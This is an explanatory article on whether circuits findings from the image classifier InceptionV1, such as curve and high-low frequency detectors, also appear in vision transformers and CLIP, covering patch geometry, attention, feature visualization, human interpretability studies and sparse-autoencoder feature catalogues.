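# Do the circuits findings from InceptionV1 hold in vision transformers?

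## The original findings and the claim that they are universal

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal units and the weights that connect them. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which assign labels to photographs. Between March 2020 and April 2021, a group centred on OpenAI published the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. The group mainly studied InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier with roughly 10,000 neurons. They went through the network neuron by neuron, described several families of units that respond to recognizable things such as curves, and came to suspect that the same families form in most vision models.

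InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, as most leading image models were at the time. In October 2020, researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which processes images quite differently. If the same features form in vision transformers, they are unlikely to be by-products of convolution. Otherwise, the catalogue that the OpenAI group began may describe only one kind of network.

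### How a convolutional network processes an image

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a grid with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer computes new grids from it. The layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights, say five positions by five. At every position in the image the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero (a step with the name ReLU). The output of filter k at position (x, y) is

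a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k,c(i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j)),

where the sum runs over the input grids c and the offsets (i, j) inside the filter. Each filter yields one grid, and the next layer takes all of these grids as its input.

In this formula, a filter covers only a small neighbourhood, so an early unit depends on a small part of the image, called its receptive field. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer. The weights are the same at every x and y, so a pattern activates the same filter wherever it appears. Circuits researchers therefore treat the whole grid of a filter's outputs as one neuron, whose activation they can read at any position in the image. The weights from one such neuron to another form a small image that a person can inspect.

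### How a vision transformer processes an image

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, by then the standard design for processing text, to images with as few changes as possible. A text transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a vision transformer, the tokens are square patches of the image. An image of H by W pixels contains HW/P² patches of P by P pixels, so a 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches gives 196 tokens, in a 14 by 14 grid.

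Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned weight matrix, the same for all patches, turns these into a vector, whose length is also 768 in ViT-Base, the smallest of the three versions in the paper. The model adds a learned position embedding to each vector and puts another learned vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence, so 197 vectors enter the first layer.

Their length never changes after that. Every layer consists of an attention part and a feed-forward part (or MLP), and each part adds its output to the vectors it received. With z for the vectors and LN for a step that normalizes them, layer ℓ computes

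z′_ℓ = z_ℓ₋₁ + Attention(LN(z_ℓ₋₁)),

z_ℓ = z′_ℓ + MLP(LN(z′_ℓ)).

Each token's running sum is called its residual stream. ViT-Base has 12 layers, and each makes two additions to the stream. The model predicts the label from the class token's final vector, which is therefore the initial vector plus 24 additions.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer of ViT-Base has 12 attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes three short vectors from every token, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, converts these dot products into positive weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values. It then multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the token's residual stream. A head in the first layer can therefore move information between opposite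 corners of the image, which a five-by-five filter cannot do.

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and maps the result back to 768. The 3,072 intermediate values are the layer's neurons, so the 12 layers have 36,864 in total. The same feed-forward weights apply at every patch, as in a convolutional network, but the resemblance does not extend to attention. At the start of training, the position embeddings carry no information about which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn the layout of the image from data.

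Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers on ImageNet alone, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs in a thousand classes. Without strong regularization, these models were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 to 300 million training images, vision transformers matched or beat the best convolutional networks. A vision transformer may therefore have learned from far more images than InceptionV1 did, so a difference between the two need not come from the architecture.

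### What CLIP trains for

The training task can vary as well. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used captions instead of a fixed list of labels. They collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Their method, CLIP, trains two networks together, one that turns images into vectors and one that does the same for text. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image's vector and its own caption's vector, and lowers it between an image's vector and those of other images' captions.

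A batch of N pairs contains N correct matches and N² − N wrong ones. If s_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, multiplied by a learned scale, the loss for image i is

−log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ).

The loss for a caption has the same form with the roles exchanged, and training minimizes the average of the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick the correct caption for each image from 32,768 candidates. This task rewards the model for using anything in a picture that helps predict what people write beside it, including any lettering in the picture. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP learned skills including reading text, locating photographs geographically and recognizing actions. To classify an image, a user compares its vector with the vectors of the class names. This way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known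 convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which ResNet-50 was trained.

CLIP is also convenient for comparing architectures, because Radford and colleagues trained eight image networks on the same pairs with the same objective. Five were ResNets, which are convolutional networks in which each block adds its output to its input, and three were vision transformers. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the ResNets end with a single attention layer instead of the usual averaging step.

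### Neurons, features and circuits

The field's vocabulary comes largely from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Circuits thread. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activations, normally read after the nonlinearity. A direction is any weighted combination of a layer's neurons. If the activations are a₁ to aₙ, a direction with weights v₁ to vₙ has the value v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ. A single neuron is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. A feature is a direction that responds to a describable property of the image, such as a curve or a floppy ear. *Zoom In* reports that features in InceptionV1 often coincide with neurons, but the definition doesn't require this.

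Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these share a hidden property by using feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels until a chosen neuron fires strongly. The resulting images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. Polysemantic neurons make a network much harder to understand. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

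Olah and colleagues traced polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a feature is spread over many neurons that also represent other features. Layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars and little else. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. This is possible because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A layer can therefore hold more features than it has neurons, with little interference as long as the features that share neurons, like cars and dogs, seldom occur together.

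The original group knew that polysemantic neurons limited their project. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network. These are models that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They revealed curve detectors that filled gaps in the known family and that the search through individual neurons had missed, even though InceptionV1 was the most closely studied vision network.

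A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In the standard example, a five-by-five block of weights connects an early curve detector to a later, more selective one. The positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later unit fires when short curves line up along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path.

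### The four findings

Curve detectors are the best-studied family. The main ones are in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 and respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation, and when the researchers rotated an image, one detector's response weakened as the next began to fire. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand, following the mechanism they had found in the network. The artificial detectors responded in roughly the same way as the originals.

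High-low frequency detectors were more surprising. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a that respond to fine texture on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other, each at its own orientation. They often fire where a sharp object is in front of a blurred background, and the next layer uses them mainly to detect object boundaries.

Most layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches that exchange no information until they rejoin. The third finding, which Voss and colleagues (2021) reported in *Branch Specialization*, is that related features gather in one branch. For instance, all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. Voss and colleagues also argued that the same grouping exists in unbranched networks and that branches only make it visible.

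The fourth finding, from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), is that CLIP has neurons that respond to one concept in photographs, drawings and written words. For example, a neuron for Spider-Man also fires for the printed word "spider". In its announcement, OpenAI identified the network as RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50, so this finding also came from a convolutional model.

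### The universality claim and its evidence

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues make three claims that they call speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks (universality). They compare these to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

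Most researchers accept that the first layers of vision models trained on natural images converge on Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges at one orientation. Olah and colleagues saw no reason why later layers would not converge too. They had seen curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully, and they showed examples of both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also mentioned InceptionV3, plain convolutional networks they had trained from scratch on ImageNet, and models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

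*Zoom In* described this evidence as "anecdotal" and outlined a stronger test. Earlier studies had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but neurons that detect different features can also correlate. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies will do so because dogs have fur. A proper test would first characterize several features and show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. It would then follow them through several layers of each model and show that the same pattern of weights connects them. *Zoom In* took neither step across models, though the high-low frequency study later partly carried out the second.

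The 2021 articles covered more networks. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* adds InceptionV4 and reports the detectors between 29 and 33 percent of the way through each network. In three convolutional networks besides InceptionV1, the detectors also used similar high-frequency and low-frequency components. An AlexNet trained on scenes contained candidate detectors for a few orientations. Voss and colleagues found that AlexNet's two-branch first layer divides into black-and-white edge filters and colour detectors each time it is retrained. The same division appeared in other architectures whose early layers they split in two, and in models trained on Places.

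All the models that Olah and colleagues listed were convolutional. They wrote in March 2020, seven months before the vision transformer was introduced. The later articles also studied convolutional networks, and the question in the high-low frequency study was explicitly about them. These networks differ in depth, filter size and wiring, but they all slide small shared filters over an image, and they all learned to classify photographs. Agreement among them is good evidence that the features are not an accident of InceptionV1, but it cannot separate the effect of convolution from the effect of photographs or of classification. The Places models do not resolve this, because they vary only the choice of photographs and labels.

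Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and recognize its entries in each new model. The table might even extend to brains, since some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors could be a feature first seen in artificial networks and later found in animals. If the claim is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. In an intermediate case, some lessons would carry over and others would have to be learned again for each model. Olah and colleagues thought circuits research would still be worth doing in all three cases, because a circuit in one network is a fact about that network whether or not it appears in others.

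### The missing comparison and Nanda's question

The group planned a more systematic comparison of curve detectors across models as the last of three articles. The first, on how the neurons behave, appeared in 2020, and *Curve Circuits*, on how the network builds them, followed in January 2021. The third never joined the thread, whose contents page lists nine articles and no such comparison. In July 2021 Distill's editors suspended the journal, citing burnout among its volunteers (Distill, 2021). They allowed existing threads to continue, so the third article could still have been published. Without it, the published case that curve detectors are universal rested largely on the examples in *Zoom In*, even for convolutional networks.

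Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who works mainly on language models, later raised the question of vision transformers in *200 COP in MI*, a post in his sequence on open problems in mechanistic interpretability. He asked whether researchers can combine the methods of the Circuits thread with those developed for language transformers, and which of them "transfer and which ones break" in a vision transformer. He suggested starting by examining the attention patterns of heads in the first layers, applying feature visualization to the neurons, and measuring how much each neuron in the final layer adds directly to the model's output. He listed the same kind of analysis of the attention heads in CLIP's image network as a separate problem.

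Nanda asked this because InceptionV1 has neither attention heads nor a residual stream, and he wanted to know how much effort the field would waste if everyone moved to a new architecture, and whether understanding one model makes the next much easier to understand. He did not think image models deserved priority, and guessed that, other things being equal, additional effort should go to language models. He also noted that very few people had worked on the image circuits.

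## What the architecture predicts, and what would count as a successful retest

We can answer part of Nanda's question from the architecture, without measuring a vision transformer. The architecture determines which pixels can influence a unit at a given depth and where in the image the same weights apply, and both constraints limit where a curve detector could form and what it would look like.

### Weight sharing and the patch grid

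When a curve moves three pixels to the right, a convolutional layer's response to it moves too. A vision transformer shares its weights more coarsely. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the patch embedding, which is the matrix that turns each patch into a vector, has separate weights for each of the 256 pixel positions. If the image moves by 16 pixels, the same patch contents reappear one token further along, but if it moves by three, every patch has new contents. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a one-dimensional signal cut into patches of length L has L different token representations, depending on where the grid falls. For 16-by-16 image patches, the corresponding number is 256.

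Early features in a vision transformer should therefore depend on the patch grid, and at least one does. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to every layer of a ViT and found a first-layer feature that responds to L-shaped corners. It fires when the corner is well aligned with the grid, but not when the grid splits the same corner across patches.

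Convolutional networks are not perfectly consistent under shifts either, because pooling layers discard positions. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measured how strongly a model's output changes as the image begins to shift, and how much each layer contributes. In vision transformers, the patch embedding contributed most. Yet across 410 trained classifiers, the paper found no significant difference in this sensitivity between transformers and convolutional networks of equal accuracy. Training evidently compensates for much of the patch grid's effect by the final layer, so the effect should be clearest in the early layers, where one would look for curve and frequency detectors.

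### A curve that crosses several patches

A quarter circle with the 60-pixel radius of InceptionV1's main curve detectors is (π/2) × 60 ≈ 94 pixels long. If the arc runs from a horizontal to a vertical tangent, it spans 60 pixels in each direction. With grid lines 16 pixels apart, it crosses three or four vertical lines and three or four horizontal ones. Each crossing leads into a new patch, so the arc passes through seven to nine patches.

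A curve is almost straight within a single token's patch. An arc of radius r departs from a chord of length c by about c²/(8r). For c = 16 and r = 60 pixels, this is half a pixel, and even from corner to corner it is only about one pixel. The edge's direction turns by about 15 degrees from one side of the patch to the other. The evidence for a curve therefore lies in how the edges in neighbouring patches line up.

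Only attention moves information between tokens, so it has to combine the pieces of the arc, and a detector for this radius cannot form before the first layer's attention step. If heads moved information only between adjacent patches, a token could receive information from a three-by-three block of patches after one layer and a five-by-five block after two. The arc spans four or five patches in each direction, so two layers would be enough, and one could be enough if heads had a longer reach. With larger, 32-pixel patches, the same arc crosses only three to five patches and turns by about 31 degrees in each.

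*Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proved that one attention layer with nine heads can reproduce any convolution whose filter is less than twice as wide as a patch. Each head copies one patch from the surrounding three-by-three block, and the output matrix then computes the convolution. Each token must store every filter's result at all 256 pixel positions in the patch, so a ViT-Base token, with 768 numbers, has room for the results of only three filters. The proof also requires much wider heads than ViT-Base has, and position encodings that depend on the offset between two patches, whereas the original ViT encodes absolute positions. Cutting an image into patches therefore doesn't rule out convolution in principle, but a real ViT would have to store coarser results, such as one curve measurement per patch.

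### Can training discover which patches belong together?

*Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) proves that a vision transformer can learn spatial structure in a simplified case. The paper uses artificial images whose patches are divided into the same groups in every image. In one group, which varies from image to image, every patch contains the same pattern, multiplied by the image's label of +1 or −1. Patches in the other groups occasionally contain the pattern with a random sign, and all patches contain noise. These stray patterns outnumber the informative ones, so a model that only adds up the evidence over the whole image is wrong at least one time in eight, and knowing the groups helps a model do better.

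Jelassi and colleagues proved that their transformer classifies almost all new images correctly and learns the groups. For every patch, the largest attention scores fall on exactly the other members of its group, a result they call patch association. The patches in a group need not be adjacent.

The assumptions are strong. The transformer has one layer and one head, its attention depends only on the positions of patches, not their contents, and the groups are small compared with the image. Jelassi and colleagues also showed that a transformer can classify the same data accurately without learning the groups. In another experiment, they filled the patches with pure Gaussian noise and labeled the images with a small convolutional network. The trained transformer made few errors, but its position embeddings did not reflect the layout of the convolution.

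A more recent theorem covers convolution directly. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer, again with position-only attention, recovers the weights of a convolutional layer with average pooling. The training patches are also Gaussian noise, but the target specifies the correct output at every position, which is far more information than one label per image.

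The theorems show that a transformer can learn which patches to combine, but not that it will combine them into a curve. In both, the model applies the same pattern to every patch in a group and averages the results, which discards the patches' arrangement. Detecting a curve requires matching a different edge orientation in each patch, in the right order.

An experiment on photographs better shows where the structure comes from. Jelassi and colleagues divided the small photographs in CIFAR-100 into square blocks and rearranged the blocks in the same way in every image. When the blocks were small, two convolutional networks lost much of their accuracy, while a ViT did as well as before. The similarities between the ViT's position embeddings looked disordered until the researchers reversed the rearrangement, after which nearby positions had similar embeddings. The ViT had learned the layout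 from the images, since nothing in its architecture favoured the original arrangement.

### A prediction for each finding

If training on photographs produces curve detectors, they should appear in any ViT trained on photographs, because the curved outlines are the same whatever network processes them. Detectors for curves with a radius of 60 pixels should be missing from the patch embedding and appear only after attention. Detectors in early layers may respond only to curves at some positions relative to the patch grid, so a test with drawn curves should shift the drawings by a few pixels at a time. If curve detectors require convolution, a search should find none, or only detectors for curve fragments that fit inside a patch.

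High-low frequency detectors could rely less on attention than curve detectors. Fine texture repeats every few pixels, so a single patch can contain both the fine and the smooth side of a boundary. The patch embedding alone cannot detect this contrast because it is linear, so its response to stripes changes sign when they shift by half a period. Measuring texture regardless of where the stripes fall requires a nonlinear step, which the first feed-forward block provides. Detectors for boundaries inside one patch could therefore form in the first layer without any exchange between tokens. Boundaries that extend over several patches would need attention, as curves do.

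Branch specialization needs restating for a ViT, which has no Inception branches. The nearest equivalents are attention heads, though they are less isolated than branches because they all share one residual stream. The claim to test is that related functions gather in the same head, and do so again when researchers retrain the model. *AttentionViz* (2023) reports two candidates in one ViT, a head that handles colour and a head that sorts patches by frequency and angle. InceptionV1's branches have different filter sizes, which could explain why curves gather in one of them. The heads in a layer all have the same design, so they are more like the two equal halves of AlexNet's first layer.

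If training on captions produces multimodal neurons, they should appear in CLIP's vision transformers as well as its ResNets, and be absent from a ViT trained only on class labels. If they appear in CLIP's ResNets but not in its transformers, training on captions is not enough to produce them.

### Three strengths of match

The weakest match is a single feature, meaning one neuron or direction in a ViT that detects curves at one orientation. Establishing even this takes several claims. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) distinguishes causality (the unit responds to the curve itself, not to something that accompanies curves), generality (it tolerates changes in radius, colour, brightness and texture) and purity (it has no unrelated second function). Looking at the photographs that activate a unit most strongly is not enough. For neuron 3b:379, the paper's main example, many of these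 show clocks, so it could pass for a clock detector. Tests with drawn curves showed that it detects curves, with responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average.

A family of features that together cover all orientations is a stronger match. Among thousands of directions, a few may respond most strongly to some curve by chance, but chance is unlikely to produce an evenly spaced set. Still, the transformer should not be held to a stricter standard than InceptionV1, whose curve neurons leave gaps, several of which *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* filled only with autoencoder features. Comparing neurons in one network with autoencoder features in the other could therefore show a difference that comes only from the method.

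The strongest match is the same circuit, the last step in the test that Olah and colleagues outlined. In a ViT, no fixed block of weights connects a feature at one patch to a feature at another. If u is the earlier feature's direction and v the later one's, the connection from patch j to patch i through attention is approximately

w_ij = Σ_h A_h(i, j) · (v · W_h u),

where A_h(i, j) is the attention that head h gives from patch i to patch j, and W_h is the product of the head's value and output matrices. This leaves out normalization and the feed-forward part. Since A_h changes with the image, researchers have to average it over images or hold it fixed. If it then depends mainly on the offset between i and j, the values of w form a small grid that a person can compare with a convolutional filter.

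The formula also implies a difference from InceptionV1. Attention weights are positive, so for a given pair of features, one head contributes the same sign at every offset. In InceptionV1's curve circuit, small negative or zero weights surround the positive ones along the arc, even when both detectors have the same orientation. A ViT would need at least two heads to reproduce both the positive and negative weights. A circuit match therefore has to mean that both models use the same algorithm, even if they implement it with different arrangements of weights. A demanding test would follow *Curve Circuits* by setting a transformer's weights by hand according to the proposed algorithm and checking whether the resulting detectors behave like the learned ones.

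### Separating architecture, images and objective

InceptionV1 and a CLIP vision transformer differ in architecture, training images and objective. If a feature appears in only one of them, any of these differences could be the cause. To isolate one factor, researchers need two models that differ only in that factor.

| Comparison | Architecture | Images | Objective | What a difference would point to |
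|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets and ViTs that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on the same 303 million images | Differs | Same | Same | Architecture |
| ResNets and ViTs in CLIP | Differs | Same | Same | Architecture, under caption training |
| One convolutional design, trained on ImageNet or on Places365 | Same | Differ | Classification, with different labels | Images or labels |
| One ViT design, trained on the same images with or without captions | Same | Same | Differs | Objective |
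| ViTs from supervised training, CLIP and DINOv2 | ViT in each case | Differ | Differs | Images or objective |
| InceptionV1 and a CLIP ViT | Differs | Differ | Differs | Any of the three |

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on images without labels or captions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares these three kinds of ViT, but their training images also differ, so the comparison can't show whether a difference between them comes from the training objective.

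Two CLIP networks might share a feature because they were trained on the same captions. A feature shared by InceptionV1 and a CLIP ViT is better evidence for universality, because those two networks have little in common beyond training on large collections of photographs.

Researchers also have to hold the training recipe fixed. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained one small ViT design on CIFAR-100 with different recipes. They measured each head's average attention distance as a fraction of the image's diagonal. With CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, the most local head averaged at most 0.024. Without it, the figure was at least 0.21. Adjacent patches on their eight-by-eight grid are about 0.10 apart, so the heads with the lowest distances attend mostly to the patch itself.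 Such heads would not join the pieces of a curve, but the result shows that a recipe can alter early attention even when the architecture and source photographs stay the same.

### Why absence is harder to establish

Researchers could show that vision transformers can form curve detectors by finding one family in one model and testing it well. That would refute the idea that the family requires convolution. Showing that a model has none is harder, because they would have to rule out every place where one could be. Every layer has a continuum of directions in addition to its individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder extracts only some of these directions, and people usually inspect only a sample of those. A test could also miss a detector because the drawn curves had the wrong radius or were poorly positioned on the patch grid.

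Failing to find detectors in a ViT is therefore most informative when the same procedure finds the known detectors in InceptionV1. The test should also cover several training runs, because a single ViT without curve detectors may have found another solution, as the transformers of Jelassi and colleagues did on Gaussian noise. Such a model would contradict the strongest form of universality, but it would not show that the architecture prevents curve detectors from forming.

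## Inspecting the units of vision transformers

The most direct way to look for a curve detector is to find the images that activate each unit of a network most strongly. Researchers can search a collection of photographs for such images or construct them. The Circuits group did both on InceptionV1, where the filter outputs were the obvious units to examine. A vision transformer has several candidates, including queries, keys, values, feed-forward neurons and residual stream coordinates, and some are much easier to interpret than others.

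### Constructing an image for one unit

Feature visualization keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the pixels instead. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) adapted the method to vision transformers. They started with an image of random noise and made eight copies, randomly shifting each by up to 32 pixels, randomly changing its colour channels, and adding noise. They ran the copies through the network and added up the chosen unit's activations at all patches. They then used backpropagation to compute how each pixel affected this total, and changed the pixels slightly to increase it. They repeated this 400 times with new alterations.

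In symbols, the procedure looks for the image x that maximizes

Σ_k [ Σ_p f_p(a_k(x)) − λ · TV(a_k(x)) ],

where a_k is the k-th alteration, f_p is the unit's activation at patch p, and TV is the total variation, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ a lot. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the alterations and the penalty, the search tends to end in fine-grained patterns that activate the unit strongly but look like noise to a person.

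Ghiasi and colleagues put each constructed image next to the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most, along with a map of the unit's activation at every patch. For one neuron in layer 5, the constructed image looked like gravel. The top photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the neuron was active on the pebbles but not on the lizard.

### Which units gave readable images

Most of this work used ViT-B/16, the ViT-Base design with 16-pixel patches. When Ghiasi and colleagues visualized queries, keys and values, they got high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. When they visualized the feed-forward neurons, read after the GELU, they got recognizable images. They attributed the difference to size. The queries, keys and values have 768 numbers each, compared with 3,072 feed-forward neurons per layer, so features in them have to share coordinates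 more often.

Another possible reason is that nothing in the computation ties a feature to a single coordinate of a key. An attention head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products, so rotating them all in the same way changes every coordinate but leaves the model's output unchanged. The GELU acts on each feed-forward neuron separately, so rotating these neurons would change the output, and features are more likely to line up with them. Feed-forward neurons differ from keys in both number and nonlinearity, so the visualizations can't show which difference matters. On either explanation, a neuron-by-neuron search of a ViT should begin with the feed-forward layers.

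In these layers, Ghiasi and colleagues saw edges and textures first, then parts of objects, and finally whole objects. Convolutional networks show the same progression, but this is weak evidence that the circuits findings hold in transformers, because any network that recognizes objects from pixels is likely to compute simple properties before complicated ones. Ghiasi and colleagues did not sort the early neurons into families, so we can't tell from their pictures whether these neurons include a set of curve detectors. They also visualized 38 variants of the vision transformer, including designs that restrict attention to local windows. In addition, they compared how much transformers and convolutional networks depend on fine detail, and examined neurons in CLIP's transformers that respond to abstract concepts.

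Activation maps from Ghiasi and colleagues show that researchers can read a ViT neuron before the last layer much like a convolutional one, as a grid of local responses. Attention allows even a first-layer neuron to receive information from the whole image, yet individual neurons stayed active mainly on the relevant patches, even in deep layers. The maps were nearly uniform only in the last layer. To investigate, Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier normally applied to the class token and applied it to the final vector of each patch instead. It was right 75.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 84.2 percent for the class token, so by the last layer every patch holds information about the whole image.

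Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) argue in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* that the large random noise in this procedure turns it into a random search for activating images. When they removed or reduced the noise, the pictures became unintelligible again. The resulting image is still evidence about the unit, because the search selects for activation. But strong noise favours broad shapes that survive it, so the search may miss finer patterns that activate the unit just as well. The ImageNet photographs are safer evidence because they do not depend on the noise.

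### Can people predict what a unit will respond to?

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how well people understand individual units in nine image models, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), a supervised ViT-B and a CLIP ViT-B. They picked 84 units at random from each model. In the ViTs, they picked only from the feed-forward layers. For each unit, participants saw nine photographs that activate it strongly and nine at the opposite extreme. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Thirty people judged each unit, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

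All nine models scored around 80 percent, and most differences between them were not statistically significant. The ViT scored lower than GoogLeNet, but so did ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022. If newer models are harder to interpret, attention is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

In the two CLIP models, a ResNet and a ViT, units in later layers were clearly easier to understand than those in early layers. The same architectures trained on ImageNet showed a much weaker trend. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on large datasets may make later layers easier to understand at the expense of early ones. Curve and frequency detectors should be in the early layers, so a neuron-by-neuron search could miss them more easily in CLIP than in a model trained on ImageNet.

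The test used photographs from the extreme ends of each unit's range, so a score of 80 percent does not mean that people understood 80 percent of a unit's behaviour. When Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs for two of the ResNets, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, scores dropped sharply. Participants also never had to name what a unit detects, so the experiment can be used to compare how predictable GoogLeNet and ViT units are, but not to determine whether any of them are curve detectors.

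### Features that no single coordinate reveals

Both studies examined individual neurons, but a feature can be a direction spread over many coordinates. Suppose a feature's direction in the residual stream is a unit vector with weights of equal size on all 768 coordinates, so each weight is 1/√768, or about 0.036, in size. When the feature is present with strength 1, it changes each coordinate by 0.036. If everything else in the stream makes each coordinate fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, this change is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and no one would notice it by looking at the photographs that activate one coordinate most. Along the feature's direction, the change is 1 and the standard deviation is still 0.2, so the feature stands out by five standard deviations.

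The difficulty is to find the direction without knowing the feature in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by describing each activation vector with a few entries from a large dictionary. In the common TopK version, a vector x of length d becomes a list z of f numbers, and the autoencoder then rebuilds x from this list:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The encoder W_enc gives each of the f dictionary features a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of the decoder W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of at most k directions, plus the constant vector b. Training adjusts both matrices and b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². An older version uses a ReLU instead of TopK and adds to the error λ‖z‖₁, which is a constant times the sum of the activations.

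The method assumes that only a few of the model's features are present in any one patch. If so, a dictionary containing the real features can describe the patch with fewer entries than a dictionary of arbitrary mixtures of them.

How much ViTs need this method depends on how often their neurons really mix unrelated features. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites Cammarata's argument that many seemingly polysemantic neurons detect one coherent pattern. It adds that whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends on which concepts people have words for.

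### A catalogue of 6,600 features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Yonsei University, 2025) is the broadest inspection of ViT features so far. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP's ViT-B/16 and a DINOv2 model with 14-pixel patches. They used ImageNet photographs for every autoencoder, regardless of the ViT's own training images. They kept only autoencoders whose squared reconstruction error was less than 15 percent of the activations' squared length.

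They then annotated 200 features by hand in each of 11 layers per model, 6,600 in total. For each feature, they looked at the patches that activate it most as well as the whole photographs. Looking at patches mattered most in early layers, where a feature often fires at only a few patches in an image, sometimes just one, and it is hard to tell from the whole photograph what the feature detects. The participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment saw whole photographs, which may have lowered the scores of early units in both convolutional networks and transformers.

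The annotators sorted the features into categories such as line, shape, colour, texture, object and position. In all three models, simple properties like colour were common in early layers and objects became more common later, the same order Ghiasi and colleagues had seen in neurons. A feature in layer 5 of the supervised ViT, for example, responds to the foreheads of various animals. The catalogue also includes the corner detector that depends on the patch grid. Other early features respond to a particular row, column or patch regardless of the image. Position embeddings give a ViT this information directly, so the catalogue includes features that depend on the architecture as well as features like those in a convolutional network.

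The "line" category covers both straight and curved structures within a patch, so the catalogue's proportions don't show how many curve features there are. The group did find features in an early layer that respond most strongly to curves at particular angles, and tested them with drawn curves.

To check whether the features are easier to understand than neurons, the Yonsei group sampled 640 displays per layer from a mixture of the two and hid which was which. Raters judged whether each display was interpretable, answering yes (1 point), maybe (0.5) or no (0). The raters were the authors themselves and 16 students who did not specialize in interpretability. Both groups gave features higher average scores than neurons in every layer. Early and late layers scored higher than the middle ones, where the authors found more abstract features, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing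 point.

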